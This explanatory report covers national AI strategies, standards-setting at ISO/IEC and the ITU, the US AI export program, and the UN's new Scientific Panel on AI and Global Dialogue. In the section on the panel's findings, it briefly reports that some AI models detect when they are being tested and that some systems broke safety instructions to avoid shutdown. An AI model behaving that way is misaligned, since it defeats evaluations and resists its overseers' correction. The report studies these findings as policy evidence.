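# National AI strategies and their stance toward multilateral AI governance

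## What is a national AI strategy, and which international bodies deal with AI?

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for what it wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it means to get it. It typically includes money for research, training for workers and plans to use AI in public services. Many governments also state in their strategies which countries they want to work with, which they want to outpace, and which international rules they would accept.

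AI crosses borders easily. A company in one country trains a model, data centres in a second country run it, and people in a hundred others use it. Governments therefore meet in international bodies, from the United Nations (UN) to small groups of allies, to discuss which rules, if any, they should share. Multilateral AI governance means the rules and institutions that many states set up together. It can conflict with national plans. A government that wants to lead the world in AI may join common rules in the hope of shaping them, or stay away for fear that they will slow its companies down.

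### Strategies, laws, orders and speeches

Counting national AI strategies requires a strict definition. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) includes a document only if it deals strictly with AI and covers a whole country. This rule excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector, such as the AI strategy of Canada's armed forces. A document can qualify whatever its title, and some of those included are called "action plans", "strategic programs" or "policy frameworks".

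A strategy usually has no force of law by itself. In the United States, for example, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a broad strategy for innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, on 23 July 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, lists three executive orders issued with the plan, on data centres, exports and government procurement. Federal agencies have to obey the orders, whereas the plan only describes what the administration wants.

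An executive order is a president's directive to the executive branch. It needs no vote in the legislature, and a later president can quickly cancel it with another order, as President Donald Trump did with earlier AI directives in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to curb individual US states' AI laws.

A parliament has to pass a law before courts can enforce it against companies and citizens. In September 2025, Italy became the first European Union (EU) member state to pass a national AI law. Stanford HAI notes that Japan and South Korea have also passed such laws.

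Speeches are the loosest of the four. When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's new strategy in June 2026, he began his speech by thanking hospital staff in Toronto, according to the transcript. Canada's commitments are in a separate document, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, and include forming "new alliances among like-minded countries".

### Leadership, standards and risk

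Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national AI strategies by their goals, methods and principles. They found that 59 aimed to make the country an AI leader and 61 aimed to build national capacity. Few of these governments can expect to lead the world, and some aim for regional leadership instead. Kenya's strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub.

Standards are technical specifications that let products from different makers work together or that define what counts as safe or reliable. A formal standard is one that a standards body adopts through its own procedure. A de facto standard is a practice that prevails because most people use products that follow it. Governments pursue both. China's government included standards in the 13-point plan for global AI governance that Premier Li Qiang presented in July 2025. A US government order issued the same month set out to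 promote exports of the American "AI technology stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and software needed to run AI. If enough countries buy that stack, American practice becomes a de facto standard.

Risk is the most varied topic. Faveri and Bhasin found the principle of ethical AI use in 68 of the 74 strategies, usually with references to privacy, transparency and trust. Explainability and reliability appeared more often after 2020. Commitments that would put these principles into practice are much rarer. Fewer than 30 strategies include legislative and regulatory efforts among their methods, 23 make human rights a goal, and 15 make national security a goal. The last figure probably understates governments' concern because, as Faveri and Bhasin point out, many governments deal with security in separate defence strategies.

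Their sample is also skewed, because it includes only public strategies in English and counts each updated version as a separate document. A government that revises its plan can therefore count more than once. The figures are a good guide to what is common, but not to what any particular government thinks.

### From 2017 to today

In 2017, Canada published what most researchers regard as the first national AI strategy, and China and Finland followed within the year. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) describes this first wave as concerned mainly with scientific leadership and industrial competitiveness. Faveri and Bhasin counted 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020 and 68 by the end of 2022.

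Since then, most of the growth has come from poorer countries. According to Stanford HAI, more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, including Ethiopia, Sri Lanka and Costa Rica. Richer countries have mostly revised their existing strategies. The new versions give more weight to safety, computing power and control over data, and many add AI sovereignty, a state's ability to decide for itself how AI is built and used on its territory.

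The best current total comes from Faveri and Bhasin, who searched 205 states and found 95 with a national AI strategy at the end of 2025 and another 30 strategies in preparation. The AI Index maps strategies but gives no total. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts more than 1,300 AI initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations in *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, but these include funding programmes and guidelines, and one country can have dozens.

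It can be hard to establish which countries have a national AI strategy. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 African countries that had adopted one as of April 2026, but it also lists one of them, Lesotho, among the countries still drafting. Faveri and Bhasin date Nigeria's strategy to 2024, while the OECD dates it to 2025. Despite these discrepancies, it is clear that most African countries have no strategy. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reported that under a third of developing countries had one.

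Governments announced more AI plans in 2026. Canada launched AI for All on 4 June, and the British government announced a package on 24 October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way to spread AI's benefits across the country, help British AI firms grow and protect the public from threats.

A published plan shows what a government intends to do, and Stanford HAI warns against reading its map as a record of progress. The *Government AI Readiness Index* from the consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) found that government strategies increasingly set out a long-term direction, but many countries still lack dedicated funding.

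### Who takes part, and what binds

International cooperation on AI takes several forms, including multilateral and minilateral. Multilateralism, in the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition, is the coordination of three or more states under general principles of conduct (cited in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). In everyday use, the word suggests a large membership and agreed procedures, as at the UN. A minilateral group is a small set of states chosen for their shared interests. One example is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI hardware.

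The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, is small enough to be minilateral, but Natorski treats it as a restricted multilateral framework because outsiders can sign up to its work on AI. 54 states and the EU belong to the friends' group of its Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme for AI developers.

Multistakeholder means that companies, civil society groups and technical experts take part alongside governments, though not necessarily with an equal say. Natorski reviewed the main AI negotiations up to mid-2025 and repeatedly found that outsiders advised at the start and governments then negotiated the text among themselves. For example, experts and campaigners helped prepare the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Governments then excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did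 not want states' positions made public.

The other distinction is between binding and voluntary commitments. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law was the first binding international treaty on AI. Declarations, recommendations and codes of conduct are voluntary, and lawyers often call them soft law. A government that ignores one may lose goodwill, but no court will enforce it.

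Soft law can still spread widely. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes countries outside the OECD such as China, India and Brazil, endorsed principles drawn from them. Voluntary technical standards spread in the same way. According to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the standards organisation of the Gulf states adopted AI standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC in January 2024.

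### The main bodies and their powers

The EU is not in the table below because its members have given it the power to make law, whereas the bodies listed there depend on what states agree to do. The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, including foreign ones that sell into the EU.

| Body | Members | How it decides | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | One vote each; a majority, or two-thirds on important questions; often without a vote | No, apart from the UN's own budget and internal affairs. Its resolutions are recommendations |
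| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the UK, the US) | Nine votes in favour; on matters of substance any permanent member can veto | Yes. Its decisions bind all UN members |
| ITU (the UN agency for telecommunications) | 194 states; companies and universities join its technical work | States vote at a conference every four years; technical groups work mainly by consensus | Its treaties, such as those on radio frequencies, bind states. Its technical standards are voluntary |
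| UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) | 194 states | One vote each at its General Conference | Not by recommendation, the form of its 2021 text on AI ethics, though members must report on what they do with it. Its treaties bind states that ratify |
| OECD | 38 mostly wealthy states | Consensus | It can adopt binding decisions, but its AI principles are a recommendation |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU takes part | Consensus, on an agenda set by the yearly presidency | No |
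| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | No |
| APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) | 21 economies around the Pacific, including the US, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei) | Consensus | No |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Its ministers' committee adopts treaties, which each state then chooses whether to ratify | Yes, any state that ratifies, including states outside Europe |
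| ISO and IEC (standards organisations) | National standards bodies, one per country; some are private | Drafting by consensus, then a ballot that needs a two-thirds majority | No, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| AI summits (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, India 2026) | Whoever the host invites | The host negotiates a declaration, and each government decides whether to sign | No |

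The Security Council is the only body discussed here that could impose an AI rule on every UN member. The ITU's list of AI initiatives up to June 2025 includes four Council meetings on AI, two of them informal, but no Council resolution. A resolution is unlikely because the United States and China can each veto it.

Other bodies tend not to combine the power to decide with the power to bind their members. The General Assembly can pass a text over a large state's objections, but the text is only advisory. It has also created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. Where decisions require consensus, a reluctant member has influence well before a text is final. An OECD government representative told Natorski that the South Korean chair of the talks on the AI principles steered the talks toward a framework that the United States could accept.

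A summit host has more freedom, because one country's refusal does not block the declaration. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). In Paris, about 60 countries signed a declaration even though the United Kingdom and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, declined.

### Four stances toward these bodies

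A government engages with an international body when it works through that body to get what it wants. For example, the Netherlands and South Korea, which had each hosted a summit on military AI, took the subject to the UN General Assembly and obtained a resolution on it in December 2024.

A country can also work through some international bodies and avoid others. The United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 but joined a G7 statement on AI four months later. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a study by the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael, describes the British approach as laissez-faire and aligned with that of the United States.

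A state rejects a body when it refuses the body any authority over AI. The US government rejects what it calls "global governance of AI", by which it means rules or institutions meant to cover all states.

The last option is to build an alternative. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement on it in July 2026.

A government can take several of these stances at once, because each describes how it treats a particular body. China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024 and proposed its own organisation a year later. The United States refuses to give global institutions authority over AI, yet it founded Pax Silica and belongs to the G7.

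## What do strategies mean by leadership, and how are standards supposed to secure it?

Most governments with a national AI strategy want to lead, but they do not all mean the same thing by leadership. A country leads in capability if its companies and universities build the best models and chips. It leads in adoption if its people and businesses use AI more than others do. It leads in rule-making if other countries follow its technical standards or copy its laws. A country can lead in one of these without leading in the others. Few of the leading AI companies are European, for example, yet dozens of countries have passed privacy laws that resemble the EU's.

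The US government expects these kinds of leadership to go together. On its web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". If that is right, a government that wants to write the rules should concentrate on building and selling AI; otherwise, committees and laws matter more.

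### What six governments are aiming for

The table compares the goals of six governments, taken from strategies and plans of 2017 to 2025.

| Government and text | Goal | Targets and dates | Could anyone measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: America's AI Action Plan (2025) | Global dominance in AI | No figure or date for dominance | Only through substitutes, such as model rankings or market share |
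| China: New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) and "AI Plus" guidelines (2025) | The world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | A core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030; uptake of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | The industry's size, yes; uptake, if officials define it; "main centre", no |
| EU: AI Continent Action Plan (2025) | A global leader in AI | At least triple data centre capacity in five to seven years | Capacity, yes; leadership, no |
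| United Kingdom: AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | An AI maker rather than an AI taker | Public computing power for AI research up at least 20-fold by 2030 | Computing power, yes; being a "maker", no |
| Japan: AI Basic Plan (2025) | The easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI | Public use of AI to reach 50% and later 80% | Use, yes, through surveys |
| India: IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Global leadership in AI and technological self-reliance | About 104 billion rupees over five years; at least 10,000 AI chips | Spending and chips, yes; leadership, no |

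Most headline goals concern capability, while most measurable targets concern adoption or equipment, so a government can meet its targets without leading. China's industry ministry put the core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan in 2025, five years ahead of target, but the industry's size does not establish whether China is the world's main centre of innovation. India had gathered about 38,000 AI chips by the end of 2025, nearly four times its target, but is still far behind the United States and China in building advanced models.

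Adoption targets also depend on definitions. The EU's wider digital target for 2030, which is separate from its AI plan, is for 75% of businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI. A company that uses no AI but runs its accounts on cloud software can count toward it. In 2025, a fifth of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Japan's target is simpler but harder to reach. In a government survey for the 2024 fiscal year, about 27% of people had used generative AI.

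Numerical targets for rule-making are rare, but in 2024 China's ministries set a goal of producing more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and of taking part in more than 20 international ones. The international target is modest, since a delegation can take part without getting its proposals adopted.

### Formal standards

A country that wants to make its practice a formal international standard needs technical experts who can attend meetings for years, support from other countries' delegations, and companies willing to use the result. In the 1980s, ISO and many governments, including the US government, backed a family of network protocols called OSI. But engineers and companies preferred TCP/IP, which was simpler and already running, and it became the basis of the internet.

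A country can also lose the vote on a standard it proposes. In 2003, China's government ordered that wireless devices sold in the country use WAPI, a Chinese security standard. It suspended the order in 2004 after the US government objected, then proposed WAPI as an international standard. In 2006, the national standards bodies that vote at ISO and IEC rejected WAPI and approved a rival standard from the IEEE, a US-based engineering association.

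The most widely known formal standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, including how to assess risks and assign responsibility. Auditors can certify that a company follows it. According to the joint committee for information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), its AI subcommittee, SC 42, approved the project plan in October 2020. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

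The current procedure is in the joint Directives of ISO/IEC (2026). In a letter to its members, ISO (2026) announced that these would apply from 5 October 2026 and replace the separate rules for information technology. The voting thresholds are the same as those that 42001 had to meet. A new standard goes through four main steps:

1. A national standards body, or another authorised proposer, suggests a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote have to approve it. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour also have to nominate experts.
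2. Experts write a draft in a working group, and national bodies comment on it. The committee's chair judges whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto.
3. All national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft.
4. If the draft then needs technical changes, national bodies normally vote again over six weeks. If it needs none, ISO and IEC can publish it directly.

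In steps 3 and 4, a text passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those from observers and other national bodies, are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments do not count. ISO describes the principle as "one country, one vote".

In December 2020, two months after the committee approved the 42001 project, ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers on the committee's page. The thresholds below are based on that membership and show how much one vote counts.

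| Who votes | Participating members needed to pass a text | Participating members needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 participating members and nobody else | 24 | 8 |
| All 31 participating members and all 16 observers, with every observer in favour | 21 | 11 |
| 20 participating members, while 11 abstain and nobody else votes | 15 | 6 |

If only the 31 participating members vote, 21 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds rule. But the ten votes against would be 32% of the total, and the text fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. It can therefore have at most seven votes against, so it needs 24 in favour. If all the observers also vote in favour, the total rises to 47 and the quarter rule allows 11 votes against. The two-thirds rule is then harder to meet, because 11 participating members voting against would leave only 20 in favour, one short of the 21 needed.

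On these figures, the United States or China would have needed seven allies to block 42001 and 23 to pass it, if every participating member voted and nobody else did. The committee has grown since 2020, so both numbers are higher today.

A country with few allies has more influence during drafting, when a good technical argument can change the text. It may also gain from delay, because under the 2026 Directives ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months. The committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from project plan to publication, so a similar project would have little time to spare.

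The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, works differently. If a standard has policy or regulatory implications, the ITU first asks member governments whether a study group may decide on it, and at least 70% of the replies have to be in favour. The study group must then approve the text unopposed, so a single government at the meeting can stop it. Purely technical standards go through a faster procedure. Once a study group agrees that a text is ready, members have four weeks to comment, and the text passes if nobody raises a substantive objection. Countries and companies that follow the ITU's technical work can therefore achieve a lot there when others don't.

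### How much influence does China have?

Concern about Chinese influence centres on the ITU, which a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, headed from 2015 to 2022. In December 2019, the *Financial Times* reported from leaked documents that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. It also reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. If so, a voluntary standard can have real effects in countries that lack the experts to write their own.

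Not every proposal is adopted, though. At the ITU in 2019, Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and internet engineers opposed it, and the ITU did not adopt it. Zhao's successor as ITU secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American.

The United States has a stronger position than China in the ISO/IEC committee on AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1's November 2024 list of officers shows 17 posts for the committee, including those in joint groups with other committees. Americans held three, including chair and committee manager, and Japanese experts held three. China had one, as convenor of the working group on computational approaches, one of the committee's five main working groups. Most of the project editors, who are responsible for the wording of drafts, also came from outside China. When the committee reappointed editors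 for eleven projects in October 2020, four projects went to British editors and one to a Chinese editor. ISO says the American chair, Wael Diab, is due to stay until the end of 2027.

This is good evidence that China does not control the committee, but weaker evidence about whose ideas end up in its standards. ISO/IEC rules require project leaders and editors to act in an international capacity, not for their country, and a delegation can shape a text without holding any post. A proper test would compare each country's submitted drafts with the published standards. Without that comparison, there isn't enough evidence to claim that China dominates AI standards, though its activity at the ITU deserves attention.

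### Regulation that companies follow abroad

A government with a large market can require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect. It works when the market is too valuable to leave, the authorities can enforce the rules, and companies find it cheaper to offer one version of a product worldwide than to make a separate one for Europe. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection regulation to its customers around the world. The EU AI Act relies on the same mechanism.

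Companies can also respond to rules by keeping products out of a market. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU new versions of its Llama models that could process images, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulators. China has a huge market and detailed rules for generative AI, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so it has no Chinese version whose rules it might apply elsewhere. China's WAPI standard also failed to spread through foreign companies, because the government withdrew its demand before they had to comply.

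Law can also give formal standards more force. The ISO/IEC committee on AI cooperates with the European committee whose standards are meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, so a voluntary international standard may become a practical way to meet a legal duty.

### Exporting the AI stack

The US government's preferred method is to sell American technology to as many countries as possible. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that American standards for developing and using AI will spread abroad with the technology. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, explains why those standards might last. Once a government has built its systems on one supplier's platform, switching becomes more expensive every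 year, and the assumptions in the original design tend to stay.

For this to work, the seller needs an affordable product that covers everything from chips to applications. According to *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei market "AI in a box" packages of chips, cloud services and trained models to customers with less technical expertise. People can also get into the habit of using free models. In its Action Plan, the US government encourages American companies to release open models, partly because these could become global standards in business and research.

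Exports can also fail because buyers don't trust the seller. Huawei sold telecoms equipment around the world, but in 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The problem for American suppliers is that their own government can cut buyers off. Lawfare reports that the US government once used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, and restored it 18 days later. A ministry abroad that runs its services on American AI has to consider that this could happen again. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that exporters address such concerns with data centres in the buyer's country and with confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it.

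### The American AI Exports Program

The July 2025 order put the Commerce Department in charge of a program to export the American AI stack. When Commerce invited proposals on 1 April 2026, its under secretary for international trade, William Kimmitt, described the aim as global AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration, the department's export agency. The US government has used "Super Intelligence" (SI) as its official term for AI since September 2026, and the program is now called the American SI Exports Program.

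Companies apply as consortia. For the first round, each consortium had to offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Commerce officials present the packages they select to foreign governments and companies as a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that the selected consortia also get faster reviews under export controls, priority in talks between governments and priority referrals for federal financing.

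Interest from American companies was strong. Commerce received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline. IANS (2026), in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, reported that this was three times the department's estimate and that officials worried about having too few staff for the work. On 16 November, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. They have only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, because several companies lead more than one consortium, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

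Selection gives a consortium government support but not an export contract, so the number of applications measures what American companies want rather than foreign demand. A second route, which opened on 30 November, is closer to actual sales. It lets companies apply for support for a specific foreign deal and supply only the layers the customer wants.

Even a signed contract would not prove that the program works. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that the administration could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. They want the administration to use the program as economic statecraft, by focusing on deals that serve American foreign policy and would not happen without government help. Judging the program by that standard would require Commerce to show which sales depended on its support.

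A deal with Qatar shows how difficult that could be. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports that on 23 November, a week after the first selection, Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. That is almost eight times as many as India had gathered by the end of 2025. Up to 200,000 of them are for data centres that US companies will operate in Qatar, and the rest are for the country's national AI company. Commerce did not present the deal as a result of the Exports Program, but it attached American rules to the chips, including customer checks and security requirements for physical and remote access. Qatar has to accept those rules because the chips need US export approval, whether or not other countries adopt American practice.

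## What can the UN do about AI, and how have governments treated its new bodies?

Governments can use the UN to gather evidence about AI, to meet and negotiate, and, if the Security Council agrees, to impose obligations on every state. The UN does not sell chips, so it cannot attach conditions to them as the US government did with Qatar. Since 2024, its members have created two purely advisory bodies, one for evidence and one for discussion.

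### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. In it, UN members decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and start a regular dialogue on AI governance. An expert advisory body had already recommended such a panel. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) describes the panel as the latest in a growing series of UN initiatives that includes the advisory body and the Compact.

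Governments needed almost another year to agree on how the two bodies would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to non-military matters, so neither can address autonomous weapons.

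| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, each in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Who leads | Two co-chairs whom the members elect, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Two co-chairs whom the Assembly's president appoints, with the same balance |
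| Product | One report a year, plus shorter briefs on single topics | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Meetings | As the panel sees fit | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Settled until | February 2029, when the members' terms end | The second session, in May 2027 |

### Choosing the 40 members

Governments disagreed over how much say they should have in the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence.

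The resolution is a compromise. Governments could nominate candidates, and the Assembly made the appointments, but Secretary-General António Guterres drew up the list after an open call with published criteria. He had to balance regions and genders, and could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. UN staff were ineligible. All candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

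Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates. Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*, a summary of a UN press briefing, adds that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates first. The final 40 came from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The members later elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

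### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly took up Guterres's list for the AI panel on 12 February 2026. It filled two seats on a UN inspection unit without a vote that afternoon, but the US delegation asked for a recorded vote on the panel. The UN's official account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

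The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine's representative supported the panel but objected that the expert Russia had nominated had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

Some supporters also had demands. The British representative asked the panel to publish its rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. The Chinese representative wanted it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions that AI needs.

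American opposition had no effect on the appointments because the Assembly decides by majority. It could still affect the panel's work, because many of the companies whose models the panel studies are American and resolution 79/325 does not entitle the panel to their data.

### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, partly because so many people review the drafts. A quick report is more useful in a field that changes every few months, but the AI panel left its wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

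The main difficulty that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes is an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make rules but may get it too late to act. The panel found that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it. One study it cites found that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The companies that build the models also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes even well-designed tests less reliable.

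The panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under human control. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel says the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not estimate how likely a serious loss of control is.

The panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so they largely decide which safeguards to use and when to release models. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

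People in those countries may use AI that developers have barely tested in their languages. One example in the report concerns Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The panel is less certain about jobs. It cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also lists over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but finds little evidence of how well they work. Neither side of the argument about common rules can therefore show much about what existing rules have achieved.

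### Why the panel makes no recommendations

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that if the panel made them, "our work would become very politicized", which would damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report because it did not tell them what to do.

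The co-chairs also had little choice, because Resolution 79/325 calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the IPCC's. The panel may describe a risk and compare responses to it, but it may not tell governments which to adopt.

In practice, the two are hard to separate. The report describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, which comes close to a recommendation. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI when he addressed the Security Council in September. The resolution restricts the panel's reports but doesn't stop members from giving their own opinions. Still, a government that dislikes licensing may find it harder to see the panel as neutral when its co-chair argues for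 it.

### Is the panel independent?

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown it was independent. The panel names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology sector. But it does not publish how much they gave or on what conditions. It has not published its members' declarations of interests either, whereas the European Medicines Agency makes its experts' declarations searchable online. The panel's secretariat belongs to the UN's digital office, which has its own policy agenda.

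Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They and their publisher also disclose their own connections to the subject. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, and the publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The criticism of the funding is sound, although the General Assembly is partly responsible. It told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encouraged voluntary donations, so the panel had to rely on donors. But under the same resolution, contributions should be public, and there is no obvious reason to leave out the amounts.

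Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter what the panel publishes. They point to the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel looks better protected from this than they suggest. Resolution 79/325 contains no such approval step, and the panel says it had full discretion over the report's content. The staff who helped draft the report answered to the panel on substance.

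Another objection is that the report smooths over disagreement. Ressa described its contents as the minimum that all 40 members agreed on. The report claims only "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It does not say which findings members disputed, even though their mandate includes documenting disagreement. Governments therefore can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise between experts with opposite views.

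The complaint that the panel favours catastrophic risks over everyday harms is less convincing, because five of the eight sections in its main chapter on evidence cover unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights.

### The first Global Dialogue

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the Dialogue the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and civil society.

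The United States attended despite its vote in February, but at a low level. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU also sent an official rather than a minister. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior official for digital policy, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

Guterres opened the session with several proposals, including a pledge on child safety and a target for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. These were his own and did not commit any government. The resolution calls only for a summary written by the co-chairs, so the Dialogue was never meant to produce an agreement in its first year.

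At a private discussion two weeks later, several experts and officials saw the meeting as a modest success, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the debate too abstract. Tanner and colleagues reported these remarks without naming the speakers, so readers cannot tell which views came from governments.

A six-month consultation before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, in which respondents ranked the topics that mattered most to them. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety.

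One likely reason is that most UN members are developing countries. A government without the computing power or staff to use AI well has an immediate interest in getting them, and little direct influence over the safety of models that companies build elsewhere. These governments may still care a great deal about safety, even though it ranked lower. The ranking is also not representative, because respondents chose whether to take part.

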